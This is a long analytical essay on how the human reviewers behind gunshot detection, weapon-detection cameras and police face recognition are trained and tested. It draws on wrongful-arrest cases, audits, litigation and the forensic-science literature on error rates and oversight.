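To assess the claim, an outsider would first need the number of test sounds and separate results for gunshots and other noises. A trainee who makes one mistake in 100 could still have a true error rate of up to 4.7%, by the 95% confidence standard that PCAST used. The outsider would also need to know how many attempts trainees get, how many trainees fail, and whether they have to answer as quickly as they would on a shift.

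The company would also have to explain how it knows the right answers. If they come from earlier reviewers' decisions on live recordings, a trainee can score 99% by repeating those reviewers' mistakes. Recordings from a rifle range solve this for gunfire, but somebody also has to record firecrackers and nail guns on a real street. Clark has said that "real-world feedback loops from humans" improve the software's classifications, so reviewers' errors could also train it to make the same errors.

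SoundThinking's better-known figure is 97% accuracy across all its customers. An audit by a firm it commissioned found 97.59% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.41%. As Max explains, both figures are based on errors that police departments reported to the company. If police found nothing at the scene and didn't report it, the alert counted as correct. Chicago sent only 27 requests to reclassify a sound in 2020.

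If the 0.41% is a share of alerts, matching it in Chicago would mean that reviewers wrongly confirmed only about one in 3,700 of the other sounds they heard. That would be extraordinary accuracy for a decision made in under a minute. The figure is more likely low because police rarely file reports about false alarms.

The company told the Associated Press that its data on millions of incidents "proves that human review adds value, accuracy and consistency". Geoffrey Morrison, a British specialist in forensic voice recognition, had taken part in a study in which software identified voices better than every human listener. He didn't know whether that would hold for gunshots, but said the company should test whether the system does better with a reviewer than alone. In terms of the earlier inequality, the company would need to publish how many of the algorithm's mistakes its reviewers correct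 and how many of the algorithm's correct answers they change to wrong ones.

### From an alert to a courtroom

A reviewer's decision can lead to a search within minutes. In Dayton, Ohio, officers who responded to an alert found no casings, victims or witnesses. They still stopped and searched Christopher Carter, who was walking nearby, and found methamphetamine but no gun. Carter went to prison on the drug charge. Max considers the search unconstitutional because nothing connected Carter to a shooting except his presence in the area.

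A reviewer's override became part of the evidence for a murder charge against Michael Williams, a Chicago man. Prosecutors alleged that Williams had shot a man inside his car in 2020. They had no eyewitness, motive or gun. Evidence in pretrial hearings showed that the algorithm had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and that a reviewer had quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

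The case began with a fatal shooting, so the sound may well have been gunfire, and the reviewer may have been right to overrule the algorithm. Reviewers are there to correct this sort of mistake. The prosecution's theory also depended on where the shot was fired, and ShotSpotter produced two location estimates more than a mile apart. A test of how well reviewers tell gunshots from firecrackers would not measure the accuracy of those estimates.

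Location was also an issue in October 2017, when Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter employee who often appears as an expert witness, testified in New York's prosecution of Silvon Simmons. Max cites the transcript as evidence that, in a high-profile murder case in Rochester, the system placed the gunfire a mile and a half from where it happened. In a California case that year, Greene's testimony showed that several employees who examined one shooting had given different addresses for it.

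PCAST would call this a failure of reproducibility. One incident can't show how often it happens, but the company could measure that cheaply by having several staff members review the same recordings independently.

The company's witnesses had testified in 250 cases in 22 states by early 2023. A witness such as Greene can explain how the system works but may not be the person who first decided that the sound was a gunshot. If the company keeps that person's name and test results secret, the defence has little chance of questioning the decision.

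### Chicago's unfinished pilot

Chicago used ShotSpotter from 2017 until Mayor Brandon Johnson ended it in September 2024, and the city has been trying to choose a replacement since. Nine firms, including SoundThinking, submitted bids. In October 2026 the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a trial of a new system in six police districts on the South and West sides. The trial aimed, among other things, to check performance under real conditions and "independently evaluate vendors’ claims", according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side* (2026).

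The trial was due to begin by 3 November, but the city halted it first. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that council members had objected and that Roberts now planned to test products from several companies, with no firm date. Nearly 72% of voters had asked the mayor to replace the old system. On 18 November, the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

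Roberts's stated priorities were effectiveness, reliability and privacy, and apparently did not include a separate test of the people who confirm alerts. A trial that only records what police find when they arrive would have the same problem as the inspector general's data, because it would not establish which sounds were gunshots.

An earlier trial in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia, is a better model. Organisations independent of the developer tested a different detector, SECURES, with live gunfire, then firecrackers and other fireworks. The study's leaders held that records from ordinary operation can't establish how accurate a detector is. Chicago could test every bidder's system this way at the same locations, without telling the companies' reviewers when. The city could then measure how often each company's staff and software together were wrong, although it would need many test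 sounds to get a precise figure. Police and residents would need advance warning, and the city would have to stop officers from responding to the test alerts.

A 30-day deadline leaves little time for this. The city could still write a test into the contract and reserve the right to cancel if the reviewers fail it.

### People who check for guns on camera

ZeroEyes, whose software looks for visible guns in security footage, is in talks to join Chicago's public safety technology pilot, according to CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system* (2026). The company's own team checks each image before alerting security staff on the ground. Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that the Chicago Transit Authority already uses the system at all its train stations and credits it with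 30 arrests.

Thirty arrests are some evidence that reviewers confirm real guns. The number of people officers stopped over an umbrella or a phone would be just as informative, as would the number of guns reviewers dismissed. The number of dismissed guns could be hard to recover because, according to a ZeroEyes executive, the company typically deletes its images within 30 days. This is good for passengers' privacy but removes material that could show what reviewers missed. An agency could keep a small sample for testing, with faces blurred.

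The Baltimore County school district told families that "trained BCPS safety professionals" validate or cancel each Omnilert alert, according to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. The district's explanation left out Omnilert's own monitoring staff, one of whom had already passed the image of Taki Allen's bag of chips.

The district's executive director of school safety was one of the three people who reviewed and cancelled that alert on a Monday evening, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The district's timeline doesn't show whether each of the three judged the image alone or one persuaded the others, so their agreement may reflect fewer than three independent judgments.

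The image would make a good test item. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the false alert on "the peculiarity of the lighting", the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Those features misled the software and the company's staff, but the district's reviewers recognized that there was no gun. Testing them on a few hundred such images, mixed with images of real guns in equally poor light, would show whether they were skilled or lucky.

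Allen's family believes that the system singles out Black people. The inspector general investigated and found no evidence of racial bias, WMAR reports. The software reacted to the position of Allen's hand around the object. That finding is about the alert, and the human reviewers could still be biased. An agency could test for this by showing them images of people of different races holding the same object in the same way.

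School officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended. In a narrow sense they were right, because the software flagged something doubtful and reviewers cancelled the alert. But the district had also sent the unconfirmed alert to the principal, supposedly "for awareness purposes". The district retrained all administrators in November 2025, and the county police retrained too. Holding back alerts until a reviewer confirms them would be more reliable than asking people to remember not to act on unconfirmed ones. But it would delay the warning by a minute or two for a principal who might be standing near a real gunman.

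The inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. A later cancellation may therefore not stop officers already on their way, so the first confirmation matters more.

The four students' lawsuit could eventually force some disclosure. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that they filed it on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the school district and the county, among others. The lawsuit accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, and its reviewers followed it correctly. The students' lawyers could ask for the company's training records and test results to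 find out whether either group of reviewers had to meet a standard of accuracy.

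## Who reviews police face recognition matches

Employees of companies and a school district review gunshot and weapon alerts in Chicago and Baltimore County, but police usually review face searches themselves. Two people need to be competent at very different tasks. The reviewer compares photographs and picks a face from the candidate list. The investigator decides what to do about the name, and has to find out whether anything other than a resemblance connects the person to the crime.

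### From a photograph to an arrest

A search begins with a probe image, a photograph of the person police want to identify. In New York, the police department compares it with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to its published policy, the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). A reviewer looks through the candidate matches. If one seems right, a second team member must review it and a supervisor must approve it before detectives receive it (CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026)). The policy calls the result "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest" (quoted in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026)). Probable cause, the constitutional minimum for an arrest, requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime.

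On paper, three people check the face before an investigator sees the name, but the case of Trevis Williams shows how much still depends on the investigator. Police arrested him in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan, after a face search led them to him and the victim picked him from a set of photographs. "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," he told CBS New York. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The case was eventually dismissed.

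A reviewer comparing two face photographs can't see an eight-inch difference in height, so even an excellent reviewer might have forwarded this match. An investigator with a description of the suspect could have noticed the difference in a minute. No face-matching test would measure whether investigators check for such differences.

### Sixty thousand federal searches

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) provides the fullest official figures on lack of training. GAO examined seven agencies in the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, including the FBI and Customs and Border Protection. Between October 2019 and March 2022, these agencies used four outside services that could search billions of photographs to support criminal investigations.

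All seven agencies started using face recognition without requiring staff to be trained in it. GAO found that the six agencies with usable records ran about 60,000 searches in total before they had a training requirement. By April 2023, only two agencies had introduced one. HSToday names them as Homeland Security Investigations and the Marshals Service.

Some staff may have taken a course voluntarily, so the 60,000 searches were not necessarily all run by untrained people. The figure also doesn't show how many of the results were wrong. A short course probably wouldn't have made these agents much better at comparing faces, but it could have taught them what they had to do before acting on a result.

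The way agents get access to these services may matter more than the missing course. An agent with an account on an outside service can upload the photograph, choose a face from the results and start investigating that person. The reviewer is then also the investigator, who has good reason to hope that the search worked. The FBI's own face search unit separates the two jobs. Its specialists review the candidates first and send the agent only the most likely one, if there is one.

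Officials told GAO that by April 2023 they had limited these services to producing leads and identifying possible victims, for example in human trafficking cases. But most of the seven agencies had no policy specific to face recognition. GAO made ten recommendations on training, privacy and civil rights, and the agencies agreed with all of them. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (March 2024), a published testimony, repeated these findings.

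### New York's missing approvals

New York's police had the written rules that most of the federal agencies lacked, but didn't always follow them. On 17 November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general oversees the NYPD, published a review of the department's face searches. The inspector general found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to the newspaper The Chief. The NYPD largely complied with a 2020 city law requiring it to publish its surveillance policies. The review included 17 recommendations, and an NYPD spokesperson said the department was reviewing the findings.

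The Intelligence Division ran about a third of its searches without the supervisor's review that the policy requires. The number of unreviewed searches is uncertain. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, first attributed all of the roughly 26,000 searches in 2025 to the division. Five days later, it attributed them to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, but still put the number of unreviewed Intelligence Division searches at about 8,700. That is a third of 26,000, so it can be right only if the Intelligence Division ran all of the searches. The one-third share is the safer figure because it appears in both accounts.

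How many errors those missing reviews would have caught depends on whether supervisors independently compare the faces or just sign a form. If they just sign, the approved searches were little more accurate than the unapproved ones.

In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants and so has an interest in the matter, had complained that the same division's Special Activities Unit was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had failed to find one. If so, those matches deserve more suspicion than the ones the section finds itself, even if both units are equally careful.

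Suppose detectives submit 1,000 photographs and the gallery contains the right person for 600 of them. The first unit finds 80% of those people and wrongly names someone in 5% of the searches where the right person is absent. A second unit then searches the 500 photographs that produced no match. These include the harder images, so the second unit finds only 25% of the people who are in the gallery. Its rate of wrong names is still 5%.

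| | Right person in gallery | Right person absent | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of names that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First unit | 600 | 400 | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| Second unit | 120 | 380 | 30 | 19 | 61% |

Although the numbers are invented, the direction of the effect is real. The first unit has already found most of the people who can be found, so most of the remaining searches have no correct match. A second unit might do better by searching other photographs, which could include the person, but a larger collection also contains more lookalikes.

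New York's policy restricts searches of outside photographs partly for this kind of reason. Each such search needs approval from the Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives or the deputy commissioner for intelligence, according to the rule quoted in the Legal Aid Society's letter to the inspector general (2025). In 2025, one unit made nearly 100 approved requests for Customs and Border Protection to search outside collections.

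A detective investigating an assault at a protest got around the rule by going through a fire marshal who had access to Clearview AI, a service that searches photographs collected from the internet. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* quotes the email the marshal sent after the arrest of the suspect, Ahmed: "Saw the news. Good work. Glad you grabbed him." A criminal court later dismissed the case, though that doesn't establish that the match was wrong. But a search through another agency's account bypasses the second reviewer and the supervisor, however well the police department trains them.

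### Searching with someone else's face

Some searches go wrong before there are any matches to review. In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and badly pixelated, and the police system returned no useful match. A detective in the Facial Identification Section thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the unit searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) made the episode well known.

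A search with such a photograph will return a list of people who look like Harrelson. A reviewer then has to compare those people with the original image, which was too poor to search. That image lacks the details that would distinguish one man from another, so even a skilled reviewer can't reliably rule anyone out, and a competent one would refuse to make the comparison.

Investigators apparently found the same practice again in the 2026 review. CaraComp reports that NYPD staff had used publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins, against department policy. This is more a failure of supervision than of skill at comparing faces, so a training course that covered only facial anatomy would not prevent it.

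### Intelligence, evidence and probable cause

On 11 November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective face recognition (RFR), in which police search with an existing photograph or recording. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage.

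Police use intelligence to decide where to look and evidence to help prove what happened. A match is intelligence because it shows only that the software, and perhaps a reviewer, found two faces alike. An officer should then make other enquiries, such as checking where the person was at the time. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't always make enough enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the match.

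"Some" and "a small number" don't give a rate. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) links the findings to 291,341 police searches. If officers went wrong in one search in 1,000, there would be about 290 cases, but this calculation is crude because many searches lead to no action. The inspectors have at least established that some working investigators have this misunderstanding, which no laboratory experiment could do.

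They also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so reviewers have more wrong candidates to reject when the suspect belongs to one of those groups. A reviewer who was equally skilled with every face would still pass on more innocent people from those groups.

The rule that a match is only a lead is much easier to teach than face comparison. An agency can state it in one sentence and use one question to check that an officer knows it, but officers who know the rule may not follow it. The American Civil Liberties Union has argued that a warning on the search result doesn't prevent wrongful arrests, because people tend to look for confirmation of a name once a computer has supplied it. A better test would be to give investigators a match and a case file that contradicts it, and see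 whether they still ask for a warrant.

Arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, resulted from a more serious form of the same error. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police who treated candidate results as probable cause when they should have investigated independently. A candidate is even weaker evidence than a reviewed match, and an officer who arrests on the basis of one bypasses the reviewer's judgment, even if a reviewer looked at the list.

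### Why a line-up adds so little

Police departments often say that they never arrest anyone on a match alone. The NYPD told ABC7 New York that it "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology" (*Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*). Such a policy can give little protection even when police follow it, because the additional evidence is often a witness who picks the same person from a photo line-up.

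A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the witness's pick, as it does for DNA evidence. The ratio is the chance that the witness would pick the suspect if the suspect is guilty, divided by the chance if the suspect is innocent. Multiplying the odds before the pick that police have the right person by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In an ordinary line-up, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people do. If a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 12. A face search, however, selects people because they look like the culprit. If the witness picks an innocent lookalike 30% of the time, the same pick only doubles the odds of guilt.

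The table compares these with evidence unrelated to appearance, such as a phone record. It assumes such a record would place 90% of guilty suspects near the scene but only 2% of innocent ones.

| Evidence added to the match | Multiplies the odds by | If half of matches are right | If 80% of matches are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witness picks the suspect, ordinary line-up | 12 | 92% | 98% |
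| Witness picks the suspect, found by face search | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| Phone record places the suspect near the scene | 45 | 98% | 99% |

Real witnesses will differ from these assumptions, but a line-up after a face search always has this weakness, because the witness is judging the resemblance that the software has already selected for. An investigator who doesn't understand this may honestly believe that two independent sources agree.

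Detroit police relied on a photo line-up when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search using a blurry image from the shop's camera had returned his driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen only a recording of the theft, and so was comparing Williams's face with the same poor footage used in the search.

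### Detroit's reforms

In a settlement announced in June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 and to change its procedures. Police there may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a search followed directly by a photo line-up. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit earlier cases in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

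Most of these changes are directed at the investigator, which seems right given what had happened since Williams's arrest. From 2019, Detroit's policy had required a second examiner and a supervisor to agree with a match before anyone passed it on. Professional examiners regard this safeguard as good practice, though New York's Intelligence Division often skipped it. Yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a photo line-up, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

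One failure doesn't show that peer review is useless, since it may have stopped many other wrong matches that nobody outside the department heard about. But it can't help when every reviewer mistakes a lookalike for the suspect, and then the investigator is the only safeguard left. Detroit's rule on line-ups specifies which evidence the investigator should get first, so this safeguard depends less on the investigator's understanding of probability.

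The reforms include fewer provisions about the examiners. The main terms don't set a minimum score on a face comparison test, so Detroit could comply fully without knowing whether its examiners perform more like the forensic examiners in the experiments or the passport officers.

### When a city has to pay for poor training

A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, concerns whether a city is legally responsible for the actions of an officer who trusted a face match. According to the plaintiff, Jason Killinger, a casino's face recognition software identified him in September 2023 as a man the casino had banned. A Reno police officer arrested him for trespassing, although he had a driving licence in his own name. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed his identity.

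Federal law, in a provision known as Section 1983, lets people sue local officials who violate their constitutional rights. An individual officer can often avoid liability through qualified immunity, which applies unless earlier law clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. Cities can't claim this immunity. But a city doesn't have to pay just because it employed the officer, since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) requires the plaintiff to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that inadequate training can amount to such a policy. A plaintiff then has to prove that:

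1. an officer violated a constitutional right, for example by making an arrest without probable cause;
2. the city's training was inadequate for situations that its officers regularly face;
3. the city was "deliberately indifferent", meaning that its policymakers knew, or should obviously have known, that the gap would lead to violations and chose not to fix it;
4. the gap actually caused this violation.

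Many claims fail because the plaintiff can't prove deliberate indifference. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Court held that a plaintiff will ordinarily need to show a pattern of similar violations by untrained employees, because a city can't be indifferent to a problem it has no reason to know about. The Court did not rule out that a single violation could be enough if the need for training was obvious. The standard example is a city that gives officers guns and sends them after fleeing suspects without teaching them when the Constitution allows deadly force.

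Killinger's best argument is probably that face matches now belong in that narrow category. A city with large casinos can expect its officers to meet people whom software has identified, and an officer who hasn't heard how such software fails may well take "match" to mean identity. Reno can answer that checking a licence is basic police work, and that one officer's lapse doesn't prove that the training was deficient. *Canton* supports the city on that last point. But if the officer trusted a computer's match over a government licence, a few minutes of training should address that misunderstanding.

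A city also benefits under the doctrine from not keeping records, because a plaintiff needs to show a pattern of violations, and a police department that never checks what became of its matches will have no pattern on file. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests in New York over five years. Those arrests might help someone sue New York, but they would help a plaintiff in Reno less, since courts usually look for violations by the same city's employees.

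Even a victory for Killinger might not lead to better reviewers. Failure-to-train liability gives cities a reason to provide a course and record who attended, but much less reason to test whether anyone learned from it. The city's training also does not cover the casino's staff, who were the first to act on the software's match.

### What police gain, and what nobody counts

Police have a reasonable case that face recognition solves crimes. In a robbery with no fingerprints and no witness who knew the robber, a detective may have only a recording, and a search can produce a name to investigate. NYPD officials told Gothamist that face recognition had helped close several "high-profile, violent cases" (*Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*).

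Britain's Home Office makes a larger claim in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. The same announcement promises an independent watchdog to oversee police use of this and future technologies. It accompanied the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to a public consultation. We can't tell from the British figure or the New York cases how many of these people the police would have caught without the technology, though they would probably have missed some.

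The number of wrongful arrests is also hard to interpret. CaraComp cites an Innocence Project count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of which involved Black people. Legal Aid's seven cases come from one organisation's work in one city, so a count of confirmed cases probably misses many. It may never include innocent people who plead guilty to minor charges or people whom police question and release.

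Most of New York's 26,000 searches a year presumably ended without an arrest, so comparing its seven cases with that total doesn't show that errors are extremely rare. Suppose that reviewers passed on a name in 20% of searches, and that 5% of those names were wrong. Detectives would have received 5,200 names a year, of which 260 were wrong. How many innocent people they arrested would depend on how well they checked the names.

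| Wrong names that investigators rule out | Wrongful arrests in five years | Share that seven known cases would represent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 13 | 54% |
| 90% | 130 | 5% |

Both rows fit the known facts, as would a much lower rate of wrong names combined with careless investigators. The arrests that become public are those in which the reviewer and the investigator both failed and a lawyer then proved it. These cases help identify weaknesses, but they are almost useless for estimating how common those weaknesses are, and they can't reveal false dismissals.

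An agency could learn more by taking a random sample of the matches its reviewers forwarded and checking the outcome of each. The results would be imperfect, because a conviction or dismissal doesn't prove whether the match was right. New York's police may once have had a better measure. CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'* reports that the department tracked the accuracy of its face recognition until 2015, when it found the error rates too high and stopped tracking them but kept using the software. That account comes second-hand from records that the department's critics publicised, so the reason the tracking stopped may be more complicated.

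Detroit's audit of its old warrants is a rare systematic review of past cases. It can find people police should not have arrested, but it starts from warrants, so it leaves out every match that an investigator discarded and every true match that an examiner missed.

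## Which standard should apply to reviewers of alerts

An audit of old cases shows where reviewers went wrong, but only a test with known answers shows how often they do. The argument for testing every reviewer of alerts as strictly as a forensic examiner has four steps:

1. A reviewer's decision can lead to a stop, an arrest or evidence at trial.
2. The decision rests on personal judgement, and often nobody checks it before police act.
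3. The accuracy of such a judgement is unknown until someone tests it on items with known answers.
4. Reviewers should therefore take the kind of tests that forensic examiners ought to take.

Reviewers of alerts should meet the standard that forensic laboratories ought to meet. Most laboratories still rely on declared tests that are often easy, so copying their current practice would achieve little. The argument for this standard is a reason to require measured accuracy, but not a science degree or an accredited employer.

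### "Only a lead"

Police can object that an alert only tells them where to look. If a reviewer mistakes a firecracker for a gunshot, two officers make an unnecessary trip. PCAST accepted that investigators may use more exploratory methods than expert witnesses, and police respond to 911 calls without requiring callers to pass a hearing test.

SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, describes its alerts differently when defending their value. In a letter to New York City's comptroller, it called the system a "strong evidentiary tool for prosecutors" and said that each detection of gunfire creates evidence for use in criminal cases (SoundThinking, 2024).

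Alerts also affect people who never go to court. In Chicago, Max counts over a thousand pat-downs and searches during seventeen months of police responses. On 948 occasions, officers who had found no evidence of a gun crime still used an alert to justify a stop. The city's inspector general found that some officers treated past alerts as an additional reason to stop or search someone. A false confirmation can therefore give officers another reason to stop or search people on the same street weeks later.

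In 2021 a Pennsylvania appeals court held in *Commonwealth v. Weeden* that prosecutors could seek to present a ShotSpotter report through a police officer who was not an expert. It reasoned that the system had generated the report automatically, so the report "was not an assertion made by a person". But ShotSpotter's staff confirm alerts before police receive them, and the court's reasoning would leave the defence with no reviewer to question. The state's supreme court later agreed to hear an appeal.

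The objection does hold for alerts that lead only to a second look. A guard who walks over to check a shape seen on camera can be held to a lower standard than someone whose decision brings armed officers.

### Complaints from customers

Officers responding to an alert arrive expecting a gun, and an empty street doesn't tell them whether the reviewer was right. This weakens the argument that the reviewer's judgement is rarely final because officers check for themselves.

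Vendors could also say that they already measure accuracy. ShotSpotter's figure of about 97% depends on police to report errors, so Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* tested whether differences in how often clients report them had distorted the figure. That check is sensible, but it can't detect errors that no client noticed. Recordings with known answers can reveal those errors.

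### A decision in under a minute

Gunshot reviewers have very little audio and very little time. According to SoundThinking's *San Francisco's Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*, they receive a recording that starts one second before the sound and ends one second after it. No one could write a forensic report in under a minute, so these reviewers cannot follow laboratory procedure unchanged.

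Reviewers who must decide quickly can still be tested. A test can use the same short clips and time limit as the job, and it can include many items because each decision is brief. The company could also vary the time limit. If reviewers made half as many errors with two minutes as with one, a city could decide whether the improvement was worth the extra minute.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns human review of AI systems that build and test software, proposes a rule that would also work for alert reviewers. The time available for a decision should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If it isn't, the system should act by itself within limits people set in advance, because a rushed approval adds nothing.

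An agency can also separate the urgent decision from the later ones. A one-minute judgement may be good enough to send a patrol car. Before a prosecutor uses the same alert, someone who doesn't know the first reviewer's judgement could spend an hour on the recording.

### What testing would cost

Making realistic test recordings costs more than the reviewers' time, since a reviewer can get through 100 recordings in 75 minutes at 45 seconds each. A company with customers in 150 cities can spread that cost among them, but a school district with three reviewers would need to share a set of test images with other districts.

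The warning that testing costs would end useful services also holds only if the services are useful, and the evidence for gunshot detection is mixed. The Wilson Center at Duke University found that ShotSpotter gave police in Fayetteville more alerts and faster responses in the areas it covered, but had limited effect on investigations and victims when nobody called 911. The evaluators had no data on whether officers confirmed the gunshots at the scene. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (Blake, 2026) concludes that in Detroit the system did not deliver the better response, help for victims or evidence that the company advertises.

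Neither finding settles whether a city should buy the system. But a city can't judge what it is getting for its money without knowing how many of its alerts are false, so some of the cost of testing is part of the cost of making that decision anyway.

### Missing a real gun

The strongest objection is that forensic scientists worry mainly about accusing the wrong person. PCAST considered false positives especially important because they can lead directly to wrongful convictions. A laboratory can usually tolerate an examiner who answers "inconclusive" too often, but an alert reviewer who hesitates over a real gun may leave a school without a warning.

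*d′* measures a reviewer's skill separately from their caution. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. If the employer demands fewer false confirmations and the reviewer becomes more cautious but no more skilled, *d′* stays the same, but the number of guns the reviewer misses rises quickly.

| False alerts confirmed | Real alerts missed |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 17% |
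| 1 in 600 | 36% |

A standard that punished only false confirmations could therefore lead to deaths. Penalties can also encourage false confirmations. Max reports that Chicago's 2018 contract set fines for the company when reviewers missed real gunfire but not when they reported harmless noises as gunfire. That gave the company a financial reason to prefer reviewers who confirm doubtful sounds.

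SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls it "absolutely false" that the company has no contractual liability for false alerts. Both accounts could be right if other cities negotiated different terms. Either way, the contract should set financial penalties for both kinds of error.

### Replacing the reviewer's judgement

PCAST might have considered better tests for reviewers only a temporary solution. It generally preferred objective methods to subjective ones because human judgement is more prone to error, bias and variation. It gave the example of drunkenness, for which courts relied on police officers to describe how a suspect had behaved and whether the suspect's breath smelled of alcohol, until chemical tests provided a measurement.

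PCAST wanted NIST to lead a similar change in the analysis of fingerprints, firearms and complex DNA mixtures, according to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds*.

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, agree with the direction but argue for a gradual approach. They cite a review of 136 studies in which predictions by formula were on average about 10% more accurate than those by clinicians. They also describe how clinicians resisted the formulas for decades, and they expect forensic examiners to react similarly. In experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they had also seen it outperform a person.

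They therefore propose six levels of use:

| Level | Who decides | When the examiner uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Examiner | Never |
| 1 | Examiner | Afterwards, if the examiner wishes |
| 2 | Examiner, with the algorithm as a required check | Afterwards |
| 3 | Examiner and algorithm together | Before forming an opinion |
| 4 | Algorithm, with a person checking that it is suitable and correctly used | No separate opinion |
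| 5 | Algorithm | No examiner |

For fingerprints, they recommend a short trial at Level 1 and then a move towards Level 2 or 3. Before the trial, a laboratory should educate and train its staff, write procedures, validate the algorithm and check that it works there. Each user should pass a competency test, and the laboratory should continue monitoring through proficiency tests and audits.

Reviewers of gun alerts had no such gradual introduction. The software has already flagged the image by the time they see it, so they start at something like Level 3. Swofford and Champod would have a fingerprint laboratory reach that level after a trial, but vendors and schools started there, often without the tests.

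Moving to Level 5 would be reckless for the camera system in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1% of its alerts required a call to the police, so without reviewers nearly every response would be a false alarm. Level 5 is a more serious option for comparing good photographs of faces, where the best software performs as well as the best people. Tests would still be needed there, because someone has to choose the photograph and type in the case number. PCAST noted that when chance matches are very rare, as with DNA, human and technical failures may cause hundreds of times as many errors as coincidence does.

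### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) rejects the idea that a better reviewer is the solution. Green compared 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, including Washington's face recognition law, with research on how people use algorithms.

Green first concludes that people generally can't do what these policies ask. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the software recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies buying an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its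 mistakes.

Green also concludes that human oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt and lets the people who chose them avoid blame. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". Yet he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the department's leaders and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they decided to use the software.

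The first conclusion is too broad for alert review. Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't verify by looking at the defendant. A reviewer can sometimes see that an alert is wrong, as the district's staff at Kenwood High School did when they saw that an object was a bag of crisps. Green's own evidence includes child welfare workers who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Whether reviewers help has to be measured for each system.

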